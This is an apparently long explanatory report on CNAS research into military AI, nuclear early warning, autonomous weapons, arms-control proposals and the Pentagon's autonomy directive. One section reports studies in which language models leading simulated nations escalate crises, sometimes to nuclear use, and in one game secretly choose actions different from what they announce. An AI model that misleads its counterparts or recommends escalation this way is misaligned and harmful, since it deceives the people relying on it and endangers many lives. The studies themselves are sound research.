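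A government might instead announce such a system to convince an enemy that the government could not back down. Horowitz and colleagues doubted that this would work, since a government can't easily prove what its software will do. Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz later tested the idea in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), using survey experiments with British members of Parliament and the public. Automated nuclear threats could seem more credible than other threats because they left people less control. If leaders reason the same way, they have a motive to build a very dangerous system.

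Uncrewed bombers and submarines could stay out much longer than crewed ones, which might reassure a country that worries about losing its weapons on the ground. But they would have no crew to disable them if they were hacked or malfunctioned. The United States lost an RQ-170 stealth drone over Iran in 2011, and a similar loss with a nuclear weapon aboard would be far more serious. Russia's planned Poseidon nuclear torpedo, at its reported speed of 70 knots, would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait. If Moscow could not recall it, the two governments might agree to a ceasefire while the torpedo was still on its way.

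### The Petrov incident

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch", and the system gave the warning its highest level of confidence. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. Instead, he correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

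Petrov thought it made no sense to begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new. He later described "a funny feeling in my gut" and said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. Scharre asks what an autonomous system would have done in his place and answers, "Whatever it was programmed to do." Programmers could have designed it to ignore small attacks, but only if they had thought of this beforehand.

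The Petrov case supports Scharre's view that people can have knowledge that a machine lacks. It is weaker evidence that a human in the loop will generally prevent a war, because another officer might have believed the screen, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. Petrov also couldn't launch anything himself. Scharre says that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, whereas Horowitz wrote in 2026 that nuclear war could easily have followed.

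Petrov's 50-50 estimate would be plausible even with an accurate warning system. Suppose a system catches 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 100,000, only about 1 percent of alarms will be real. If a severe crisis raises that chance to one in 1,000, about half of alarms will be real.

Suppose AI made false alarms ten times rarer. In calm times, ten out of every eleven alarms would still be false, but the crew would see so few alarms that they would probably find the next one more convincing. Horowitz and colleagues suggest a modest remedy, which is to have the screen show what the sensor measured. If Petrov's screen had shown "flash" instead of "launch", he would have decided for himself what the flash meant.

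### Why an insecure state might automate more

Whether a 50 percent chance of attack is enough to act on depends on what a state would lose by waiting. A state with a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate even after a nuclear attack, loses little. Let *L* be the harm from launching at a country that has not attacked, and *W* the extra harm from waiting if the attack is real. Launching on warning can only appear worthwhile if the probability of a real attack is above

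*L* / (*L* + *W*)

If *L* is 99 times as large as *W*, the state should wait unless it is 99 percent sure. If the state expects to lose its whole arsenal, *W* may look as large as *L*, and the threshold falls to 50 percent. Such a state also has more reason to accept unreliable automation that would speed up its response.

Horowitz and colleagues therefore expected the most dangerous automation in states that are unsure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. They cite research by Lora Saalman, who found that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, while American officials had the opposite priority. A government that worries more about missing an attack might see an officer who doubts a warning, as Petrov did, as a weakness in the system.

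AI might also make states less secure by helping enemies find their mobile missiles and submarines. The three authors think many writers exaggerate this danger. An attacker would have to find every weapon, track it and destroy it before it moved or fired. Even with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 20 independent launchers, an attacker would destroy all 20 only about 36 percent of the time, and one surviving missile could destroy a city. Small underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, and they can't easily send data through water. But a government that wrongly believes its submarines are vulnerable may still put its forces on higher alert or let junior commanders launch.

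Conventional wars could add to this pressure. A state that expects machines to defeat its army within hours may threaten to use nuclear weapons early. An autonomous weapon might also hit a command post that controls both conventional and nuclear forces, and the enemy could mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack.

The paper also describes ways AI could make nuclear war less likely. Software that sorts sensor data quickly could give leaders more time to decide and more confidence that no attack is under way. Drones could relay messages if an enemy destroyed communications satellites, so leaders would have less reason to fear losing contact with their forces. Cheap robotic weapons might help weaker states defend themselves without nuclear threats. The paper leaves open whether the good effects would outweigh the bad.

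### What happens in simulated crises?

RAND tried some of these ideas in a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players acted as governments in a future confrontation in East Asia in which both sides had autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to inadvertent escalation, and players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy they allowed. A single game shows that this chain of events is plausible, but not how often it would happen.

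Language models later allowed researchers to run many more games, though these games test what a model recommends rather than how automated weapons interact. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and a few games ended in nuclear use. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their choices.

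In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and informed only the model whose action had been replaced. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model ever gave way or withdrew, although some reduced the violence. One model that seemed passive in open-ended games was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it would otherwise lose. This fits the CNAS concern about time pressure, but no people played the same games for comparison.

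Models were less likely to choose nuclear options in the largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on thousands of variations of 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 percent of the time. Most of these choices were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 percent of its answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This may reflect how North Korea is portrayed in their training data, or it may be a reasonable judgment about a weak state's position, but the study's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

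Jensen and colleagues asked the models each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. The models also had to choose from a short list of options, and no answer counted as correct. Other work suggests that users can change the results fairly easily. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical interventions substantially reduced escalation in an earlier study's wargame. These experiments don't show what a government would do with a model's advice, but they give officials a good reason not to rely on a model's single answer during a crisis.

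### How large are the effects likely to be?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI affects nuclear stability. He thinks psychology and the habits of organizations will matter more than the technology.

Horowitz gives the skeptics' case more space than the 2019 paper did. Many of the frightening scenarios require governments to act against their own interests. Militaries want their weapons to work, leaders dislike giving up control over when to use nuclear weapons, and war planners already allow for a rapid conventional defeat. These are good reasons to doubt that many governments will automate a launch decision, but they are less reassuring about smaller changes, such as a warning program that a tired crew has learned to trust. Horowitz admits that Russia's interest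 in uncrewed nuclear weapons is a large exception.

Some historical evidence also supports the skeptics. In a 1995 article, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three wars since 1816 that began because one state feared an imminent attack and struck first. Leaders seem to be more reluctant to strike first than many theories of crisis instability assume, though the leaders Reiter studied usually had more than a few minutes to decide.

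To reconcile the two views, Horowitz proposes that trust in a new technology passes through three stages. At first people expect too much of it, which is when automation bias is most dangerous. After some failures they trust it too little, even as it improves, much as Union generals in the American Civil War were slow to adopt repeating rifles that already worked. With experience, their expectations match what it can do. Whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely could therefore change from one decade to another.

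He still expects the greatest risk-taking from states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear first strike, such as North Korea and possibly Pakistan. He adds that autocrats may like automation because it reduces their dependence on soldiers who might disobey.

It is hard to see how early warning could reach the third stage. Drone crews can learn how far to trust their software from thousands of flights, including ones in combat, but early warning crews have only false alarms and simulations to learn from because they have never seen a real nuclear attack. Horowitz and his co-authors pointed out in 2019 that a warning system may work well through years of peace and still give leaders little reason to trust it in a crisis.

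## What agreements and limits did CNAS authors propose?

In their January 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre listed thirteen confidence-building measures, steps such as notification, transparency or agreed conduct that might lower the risk of military AI causing an unintended war. They offered the list for discussion and did not endorse any item on it. Most of the measures would not limit which weapons a state could build.

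The idea comes from the Cold War. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow each accepted that the other might start a war deliberately, but neither wanted a misunderstanding to start one. In June 1963 they agreed to create a hotline between their leaders. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous maneuvers by their navies and set up regular consultations.

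Later agreements had mixed results. India and China had rules for their disputed border, but their soldiers still fought there in 2020. However, both sides mostly kept their promise not to use firearms, which probably saved lives.

### Talking and testing

Eight of the thirteen measures involve dialogue, stated principles or testing.

| Measure | How it would work | Risk it addresses | Drawback the authors admit |
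|---|---|---|---|
| Public norms | A state announces principles for its own military AI | Careless adoption | The principles ring hollow if the state ignores them |
| Unofficial expert talks | Academics from rival states meet without committing their governments | Mutual ignorance | Nobody has to act on what they learn |
| Military-to-military talks | Officers privately ask how a rival's new system will behave | Misreading a drone's actions | They are hardest to hold when distrust is greatest |
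| Code of conduct | States agree on written rules, binding or not | Unsafe adoption and mistrust | Disputes over details may sink it, and honest states lose if others cheat |
| Public support for testing | Leaders stress testing and pay for it | A race to the bottom on safety | A state may say one thing and do another |
| Openness about test procedures | A state publishes how it tests, without technical details | The same race | Rivals may learn to build better weapons |
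| International testing standards | States agree on what counts as a good test | The same race | Nobody can enforce or verify them, and they may also improve rivals' weapons |
| Joint civilian safety research | Scientists cooperate, as Americans and Soviets did on the Apollo-Soyuz space mission | Accidents and mistrust | The results may help rivals' armed forces |

The Pentagon had already tried the first of these in 2020, when it adopted principles that require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Horowitz and Scharre thought such statements could also be useful inside a government, because an official who wants more testing can cite them.

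Like Danzig's plan to help opponents control their technology, the testing measures would give an opponent more reliable weapons if they worked. The two authors say only that governments must weigh this danger against the danger of accidents. Which is greater probably depends on how likely a deliberate war is, because an unreliable drone can cause an accident on any peacetime patrol, while a more reliable one does its extra harm mainly in a war. A government that expects to fight soon therefore has little reason to help, although that is also when an accident would be most dangerous.

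### Two uncrewed ships near a reef

The most developed proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled on the 1972 U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Horowitz and Scharre also take ideas from prize law, which European states developed for warships and privateers that spent long periods out of contact with their governments. Prize law covered which ships a captain could attack, how ships identified themselves and what happened to captured crews. Some of the same questions apply to a drone operating without a radio link.

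Rules about conduct are easier to monitor than most limits on AI, because a rival navy can see whether a drone keeps its distance even though it can't read the drone's code.

In an invented example, two armed, uncrewed ships from navies A and B are ten nautical miles apart near a disputed reef, heading straight for each other at 20 knots. A's programmers have set their ship to aim its targeting radar at any vessel that comes within two miles. B's programmers regard targeting radar as the last step before a missile launch, so they have set their ship to fire when it detects that radar.

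Without an agreement, the ships are two miles apart after 12 minutes. A's ship turns on its radar, B's ship fires, and A's ship fires back if it can. Both programs have worked as intended. A's government must decide whether B ordered an attack, and B's government may not yet know that its ship has fired. B can truthfully say that no commander wanted this, but A has little reason to believe it.

Now suppose the navies have agreed to notify each other before sending such ships to the area. Ships that come within five miles of each other must turn to starboard. They may not aim targeting radar at each other and may fire only if fired on first. After seven and a half minutes, both ships turn away. If a fault keeps A's ship on its course, B's ship still turns and holds its fire, and B's officers use a hotline to ask what is happening. A may be unable to recall its ship, but it can at least tell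 B that the ship is out of control.

The agreement would make an accident less likely, but the rule about firing second still relies on software to recognize an attack. According to Scharre, a Patriot battery in Iraq reacted to a missile that did not exist. A ship with a similar fault would fire in response to an attack that had not happened.

Horowitz and Scharre worry more about states that break the rules to gain an advantage. In the First World War, a submarine that obeyed prize law had to surface before attacking a merchant ship, which left it exposed, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A promise not to shoot first would be just as hard to keep if the first salvo was likely to decide the battle. It may be somewhat easier to keep with uncrewed ships, because a navy that waits risks losing a ship but no crew.

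A state could also start on its own by announcing how its drones will behave. The authors compare this to declaring that one will drive on the right and suggesting that others do the same. They saw some interest in China, where Senior Colonel Zhou Bo had written in February 2020 in favor of confidence-building measures on military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example. But the United States and China had already signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, and the incidents continued.

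As a smaller measure to support the agreement, militaries could mark their drones with paint, lights or radio signals to show how much autonomy they have. A rival could then judge whether a person had probably chosen a threatening maneuver. The authors admit that states might lie, and that a signal a rival trusts but misunderstands could be worse than none. Marking a ship as uncrewed could also invite interference. China seized an American underwater drone in 2016, and would presumably have been more hesitant to seize a vessel with sailors aboard.

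States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as a demilitarized zone or the airspace along an airline route, to prevent unplanned encounters and protect civilians. But the most dangerous areas are usually disputed by two states, and either may fear that keeping its systems out would weaken its claim.

### Limits on AI in nuclear forces

The last two measures are closer to arms control. Under the first, nuclear powers would promise that people will make every decision to launch, which would rule out automatic retaliation and is meant to prevent a malfunction from starting a nuclear war. The authors concede that a state without a system like the Soviet Perimeter might launch sooner on a doubtful warning. A state that wanted such a system could refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. They think cheating would do little harm to the other signatories, since most would sign only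 if they already meant to keep people in control.

The second measure would ban nuclear-armed uncrewed bombers, submarines and other recoverable vehicles, so that a crew is always aboard to stop an unwanted launch. As far as the authors knew, no state had such vehicles in service, which would make the ban easier to agree to because states would have none to scrap. But some states may want them for their endurance, and Russian officers had raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber.

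The ban would not cover missiles and other one-way weapons. This is a large gap because it might exclude Poseidon, the Russian uncrewed nuclear weapon that most worried CNAS authors. The authors thought Poseidon could count as a launch vehicle or not, depending on its design.

### When has arms control worked?

In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Megan Lamberth reviewed attempts to restrict weapons from ancient times onward and concluded that success depends on whether states want the limit and whether it is practical. For states to want a limit, the weapon must seem more horrible or destabilizing than useful. To be practical, the limit needs a clear line between what is allowed and what isn't, rules that forces can follow in war, some way to see whether others comply, and as few necessary participants as possible.

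A weapon's usefulness matters most in whether states give it up. Most states have given up poison gas, but the nuclear powers have kept their bombs, which cause far more suffering. Simple, complete bans also tend to last longer than partial ones. The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held, partly because armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Limits on submarines and aerial bombing that allowed some uses and forbade others collapsed in wartime.

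Scharre and Lamberth found that it made little difference whether an agreement was legally binding, and that fear of retaliation was more effective. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against an enemy that could retaliate with gas.

New technology makes agreements harder to draft. In 1899, delegates at The Hague banned projectiles filled with gas but not canisters, which Germany later used to release gas. The authors therefore recommend defining a new weapon by its intended effect, as the ban on blinding lasers does, and leaving out technical details that may change.

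The history of arms control can't show how much the agreements themselves achieved, because a ban on a weapon nobody wants will look successful whatever its wording. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that many successful bans covered weapons of little military value.

AI does badly on several of their criteria. Because it is widely available, many states would have to take part in any agreement. A "no AI" rule would be about as unclear as a "no industrialization" rule would have been in the late 19th century. Compliance is also hard to verify, because a missile that chooses its own target can look exactly like one that doesn't. They consider four ways to address this.

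| Approach | What others would check | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive inspections | The software | Inspectors may discover vulnerabilities, and the owner can change the software after they leave |
| Physical limits | Size, range, payload or warhead | The limit also covers weapons without AI |
| Rules of conduct | How a system behaves near others | Much behavior is invisible, and an update can change the rest |
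| Limits on computing hardware | Specialized chips and large computing facilities | States without access may build their own industry, and more efficient software may need less hardware |

Software updates are a particular problem for inspectors. A state could break a software treaty by sending the forbidden version to its whole fleet soon after inspectors leave, whereas breaking a missile treaty requires building missiles, which takes time and may be visible from space. Continuous monitoring might catch the forbidden update, but an alarm set off by a routine update just before a war could itself be dangerous.

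Scharre and Lamberth ruled out a ban on all military AI but did not list which narrower bans were feasible. Their clearest example of a possible ban concerns swarms of small drones that attack people. Because nobody can tell a smart drone from a simple one, states could ban all armed small drones. That may have been worth discussing in October 2022, but the war in Ukraine has since made small drones indispensable to both armies. By Scharre and Lamberth's reasoning, states are unlikely to give them up now.

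Rules for how uncrewed ships behave look more promising, because the ships' behavior is visible and a few navies could agree on the rules. Compliance with limits on AI in nuclear command would be almost impossible to observe, but Horowitz and Scharre argued in 2021 that a state with its own reasons for keeping people in control can promise to do so without verifying that other states do the same.

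*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) again proposed early steps that could make later limits more likely to succeed. This would require patience, among other things. According to the 2022 report, the leading powers met to discuss arms control in 17 different years between 1874 and 1938, and many of the limits they agreed on failed in war.

### Work's seven principles

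Work preferred rules for the people who use weapons over limits on the weapons. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) contains seven, which he wanted the Pentagon to consider adopting and to promote abroad. In shortened form, they are:

1. A responsible human chain of command oversees every use of these weapons.
2. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill, including by activating an autonomous weapon.
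3. People can never transfer responsibility for the use of force to a machine.
4. Anyone who authorizes or operates such a weapon must know enough about it, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful.
5. Once a person has started an attack, the weapon may complete it without further oversight, within authorized limits that include area and time.
6. A deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack is enough human judgment, so keeping a person in or on the loop afterward is optional.
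7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving and investigate every unintended engagement against noncombatants.

The fifth and sixth are the controversial ones. Work defends them by citing the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armored vehicles. Each munition selects a vehicle and strikes it within seconds, so requiring a person to approve every strike would take 40 operators. He warns that under such a rule commanders might go back to unguided weapons, which would kill more civilians.

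The CBU-105 is an easy example for Work's side because its munitions can cover at most about 15 acres and a person has already chosen the group of vehicles. Work also describes LOCAAS, an experimental American weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, an area more than 2,600 times as large. The Pentagon never fielded it because officials thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high. Work cites this as proof of the military's caution, but his principles set no maximum area or time and could have allowed LOCAAS, and other officials might decide to field such a weapon.

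Work thanks Scharre and Horowitz for comments on his draft, but his sixth principle makes optional the approval step that Scharre had called a natural fail-safe. Some in the US Army still follow the approach. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux 2026), a monograph from the Army's Strategic Studies Institute, offers its own principles for employing lethal autonomous weapons.

### The case for a ban

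Human Rights Watch has called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons since its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. It argues that machines lack the judgment to distinguish civilians from fighters and to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, as the law of war requires. It also fears that courts could not hold anyone responsible for a killing that nobody intended or foresaw.

The International Committee of the Red Cross took a narrower position in May 2021. It asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. It would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation, and require human supervision. Campaigners against killer robots add that software may carry over racial bias, and that a machine which selects people from sensor data treats them as objects. If the second objection is right, such a killing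 would be wrong even if the machine hit the intended person.

Work replies that the law binds people, not machines, so the commander remains responsible. This doesn't fully answer Human Rights Watch. It identifies a person to investigate, but a commander who took every reasonable precaution may have committed no crime, and the victims' families would still have nobody to hold to account. His argument about accuracy is stronger. In 1988 the overloaded crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, and Work suggests that better software for combining the ship's data might have prevented it.

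Scharre and Lamberth object on practical grounds. They quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who doubts that a ban can be called successful if the states that make or use the weapon don't join. Yet they count the bans on antipersonnel land mines and cluster munitions as largely successful, although the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. Campaigners can fairly cite those treaties as precedents, but both have since weakened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbors of Russia, gave notice that they would leave the land mine treaty. Their withdrawal fits Scharre and Lamberth's view that states rarely maintain restraint once a weapon seems necessary.

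Scharre and the Red Cross disagreed mostly about autonomous weapons that attack ships, radars and vehicles. Their positions were closer on autonomous weapons that target people, for which Scharre saw hardly any use. In 2019 he and six others, including Arkin and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a prominent supporter of a ban, proposed a temporary moratorium on these weapons, with possible exceptions.

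None of the three CNAS papers answers the argument about dignity. Better testing can't answer it either, because the argument applies even to a machine that makes no mistakes.

### What became of the proposals

Governments have adopted weak versions of two of the measures from 2021. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should test systems carefully, train operators and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. This is close to the code of conduct among like-minded states that Horowitz and Scharre called a second-best option. The declaration isn't legally binding, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it. The first version also included keeping human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons,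 but the version other states endorsed that November did not.

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed that people should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement doesn't provide for verification or cover warning systems or software that advises leaders. It probably required neither country to change its plans, as Horowitz and Scharre had expected of such a promise, but it is still notable as a joint statement by the two governments. No rival powers have announced an autonomous incidents agreement, the measure that would best address encounters like the one near the reef.

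The UN talks have moved slowly. In 2023, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave an expert group three more years. Stop Killer Robots described this mandate as "far from negotiating an actual outcome" in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. WILPF, a women's peace organization, reported that the number of states willing to negotiate from the group's draft text rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026. The group's chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on September 4.

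Stop Killer Robots (2026) called in August for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations before the convention's review conference in November. They got less than they wanted when the conference ended on November 21. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement leaves open whether any future rules will be binding.

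The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a treaty. The states that want one could negotiate elsewhere, as others did for land mines and cluster munitions. By Scharre and Lamberth's criteria, such a treaty would do little to restrain the major military powers as long as they value these weapons, though it might make the weapons harder to justify in public.

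## What did the authors do in government, and what changed in January 2023?

The United States has opposed binding international rules on autonomous weapons, but its military has had a written policy on them, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. Before joining the think tank, one CNAS author led the group that drafted the directive. Another ran the office in charge of it when the Pentagon revised it in January 2023.

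### Who held which post

Before he wrote about the directive, Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted its original version, according to the introduction to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He was on the staff of the under secretary of defense for policy, a post that CNAS co-founder Michèle Flournoy had held from 2009 until early 2012.

Work was under secretary of the Navy before he became chief executive of CNAS in 2013. He returned to the Pentagon as deputy secretary of defense in May 2014 and stayed until July 2017. As deputy secretary, he alone could waive the directive's review of new weapons. The department amended the directive once while he was there, in May 2017, and changed only titles and references. In April 2017 Work set up Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone video. He wrote his seven principles after returning to CNAS.

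Allen left CNAS to become director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon had created in 2018 to speed its adoption of AI. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the center into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Allen moved that year to another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

Horowitz spent 2013 on a fellowship in the Pentagon's policy office before he helped direct the Ethical Autonomy Project. He returned to the Pentagon in 2022 as the first director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which was responsible for the directive. He later became deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities.

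### What the 2012 directive required

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) on November 21, 2012. Human Rights Watch had published *Losing Humanity*, its call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, two days earlier. The directive could not have been a reply, because such documents take months to clear the Pentagon. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), no other country had yet announced a policy on fully autonomous weapons.

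The directive assigned responsibility for autonomy in weapons to particular officials and set guidelines to make unintended engagements rarer and less harmful. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Neither version defines "appropriate". American diplomats called the phrase deliberately flexible in their 2018 paper for the UN talks, because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and the task. They also distinguished judgment from control. An operator who reflexively approves every strike a machine recommends has full control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment, while a commander who studies an area carefully and then launches a weapon that nobody can recall may exercise a good deal. The rule can therefore be stricter than requiring a human in the loop in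 some cases and much looser in others.

Most of the directive concerns testing and design. A weapon has to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. It must finish its attack within the time its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. Trained operators need controls they can understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. If engineers change the software after the main operational tests, they have to test it again to make sure the safety features still work.

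On top of this, three senior officials had to approve some weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The 2012 directive spared three groups of weapons from that review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means against equipment, such as some forms of jamming.

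An uncrewed vehicle with semi-autonomous weapons was also not allowed to select and attack new targets by itself if it lost contact with its operator. This rule is close to the "fail-safe" setting that Scharre described four years later. A "fail-deadly" vehicle would have needed senior approval.

### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

The directive lets a service have an autonomous weapon if the weapon passes the review or qualifies for an exemption, and it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Many people believe that it bans autonomous weapons, or at least requires human approval for each shot. Allen tried to correct both mistakes in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), where he pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy.

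Within a week of the Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, one critic, Gubrud (2012), wrote in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the directive seemed to reject a ban on autonomous weapons and presumed that the United States would develop and use them.

Pentagon officials have encouraged the confusion. In June 2026, one told Bloomberg News that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may describe current practice, but the directive does not require it. Even the ban on selecting people as targets only limits which weapons are exempt from review. A service that wanted an autonomous weapon for use against people could still submit it for review.

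### The two texts compared

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* on January 25, 2023. The table compares the most important clauses.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
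| Who approves fielding | The same three | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman |
| Supervised defense of people | Exempt if the weapon is defending a crewed base or is aboard the crewed vehicle it defends | Also exempt if the weapon is elsewhere and defends over a network |
| Supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles | Needs senior review | Exempt if it attacks only equipment |
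| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Loss of contact | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle may not select new targets | No separate rule, but any intended autonomous mode means the weapon is not exempt as semi-autonomous |
| AI | No mention | Must follow the Pentagon's five ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy |
| Working group | None | Ten offices advise the reviewers |
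| "Specific target group" | No definition | A particular formation or flotilla, not a type of tank or aircraft |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot remove the legal review | Has no such exception, though a separate clause still requires legal reviews |
| Cyber weapons | Outside the directive | Outside the directive |

The new exemption for uncrewed vehicles is the clearest loosening. Under the 2012 rules, a supervised gun that shot down incoming missiles needed senior review if it was on a drone ship but not if it was defending a crewed one. Removing that difference makes sense for a navy that wants to protect its drones, but the drafters went further. The exemption for crewed ships and bases covers only "local defense" against sudden or massed attacks, while the clause on uncrewed vehicles contains neither limit. A service could try to use that clause for a supervised weapon that destroys a distant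 launcher before the launcher fires at a drone.

Other changes are stricter. Under the definition of a specific target group, a service can't call a weapon semi-autonomous if it is ordered to attack "any tank of this model." The 2023 directive also counts operational use of prototypes as fielding, so a rushed program can't avoid the review by calling its weapons experimental. Reviewers now have to consider risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before a weapon is fielded, they must also see a plan for monitoring it in use and proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended.

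Some of the rewording weakens the Pentagon's claims. The 2012 directive called for testing to "ensure" that weapons would work as expected, while the 2023 version requires only "sufficient confidence" that they will. The new wording more accurately reflects what tests can do, and Scharre had made much the same point about testing in 2016. But a new sentence in the definition of failure describes minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

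The drafters also removed the word "human" in many places, so that "human operator" became "operator". Both versions define an operator as a person, so this change is less alarming than it looks. They also dropped the phrase "loss of control", which in 2012 referred mainly to an enemy or other unauthorized party taking over a weapon. The new text refers instead to unauthorized parties "interfering" with one. An unintended engagement no longer has to cause damage, so a missile that misses a friendly aircraft now counts as one.

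### A radar-hunting drone goes through the review

A hypothetical Air Force drone carries four missiles and can stay in the air for up to six hours. It searches a box 30 miles on each side for mobile air defense radars. While its radio link works, an operator approves each target. If the enemy jams the link, the drone attacks any radar in the box that matches its library of enemy signals.

This drone doesn't count as semi-autonomous, even though a person normally approves the targets, because the program's managers intend it to choose targets itself when the link fails. "Any matching radar" also isn't a specific target group. The drone doesn't defend anything and its missiles are lethal, so no other exemption applies and it needs senior review.

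Before formal development, three officials have to verify seven things. One is human judgment, where the Air Force could argue that a commander will choose the box, the hours and the kinds of radar, after checking for friendly and civilian radars. The officials could accept that, even though nobody will choose the specific radar the drone hits. They would check that the drone stops attacking if it drifts out of the box, that its design and planned use account for something like an airport radar inside the box, and that engineers have designed it to resist hacking and limit failures. They also need a test plan, a plan for following the AI principles and a preliminary legal review. Any of the three officials can stop the program by refusing to approve it.

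Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials look for evidence, including test results against a realistic enemy and a final legal review, instead of plans. They also check that operators have the training and doctrine to understand what the drone can and can't do.

Suppose the tests suggest that one flight in 200 would include an attack on the wrong radar, and the Air Force wants 300 drones. If each drone flies once, the Air Force should expect 300/200 = 1.5 such attacks. But if a bad entry in the shared library made every drone fail on the same day, they could fire up to 300 × 4 = 1,200 missiles at the wrong targets. Officials have to consider the consequences of failure, but the directive doesn't require them to calculate the larger number. Scharre had asked militaries in 2016 to calculate it, and called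 it aggregate damage potential.

Small changes to the design would alter the result.

| Version of the drone | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| As described | Review | Review |
| Waits or goes home if jammed | Exempt | Exempt |
| Jams radars instead of destroying them | Exempt | Exempt |
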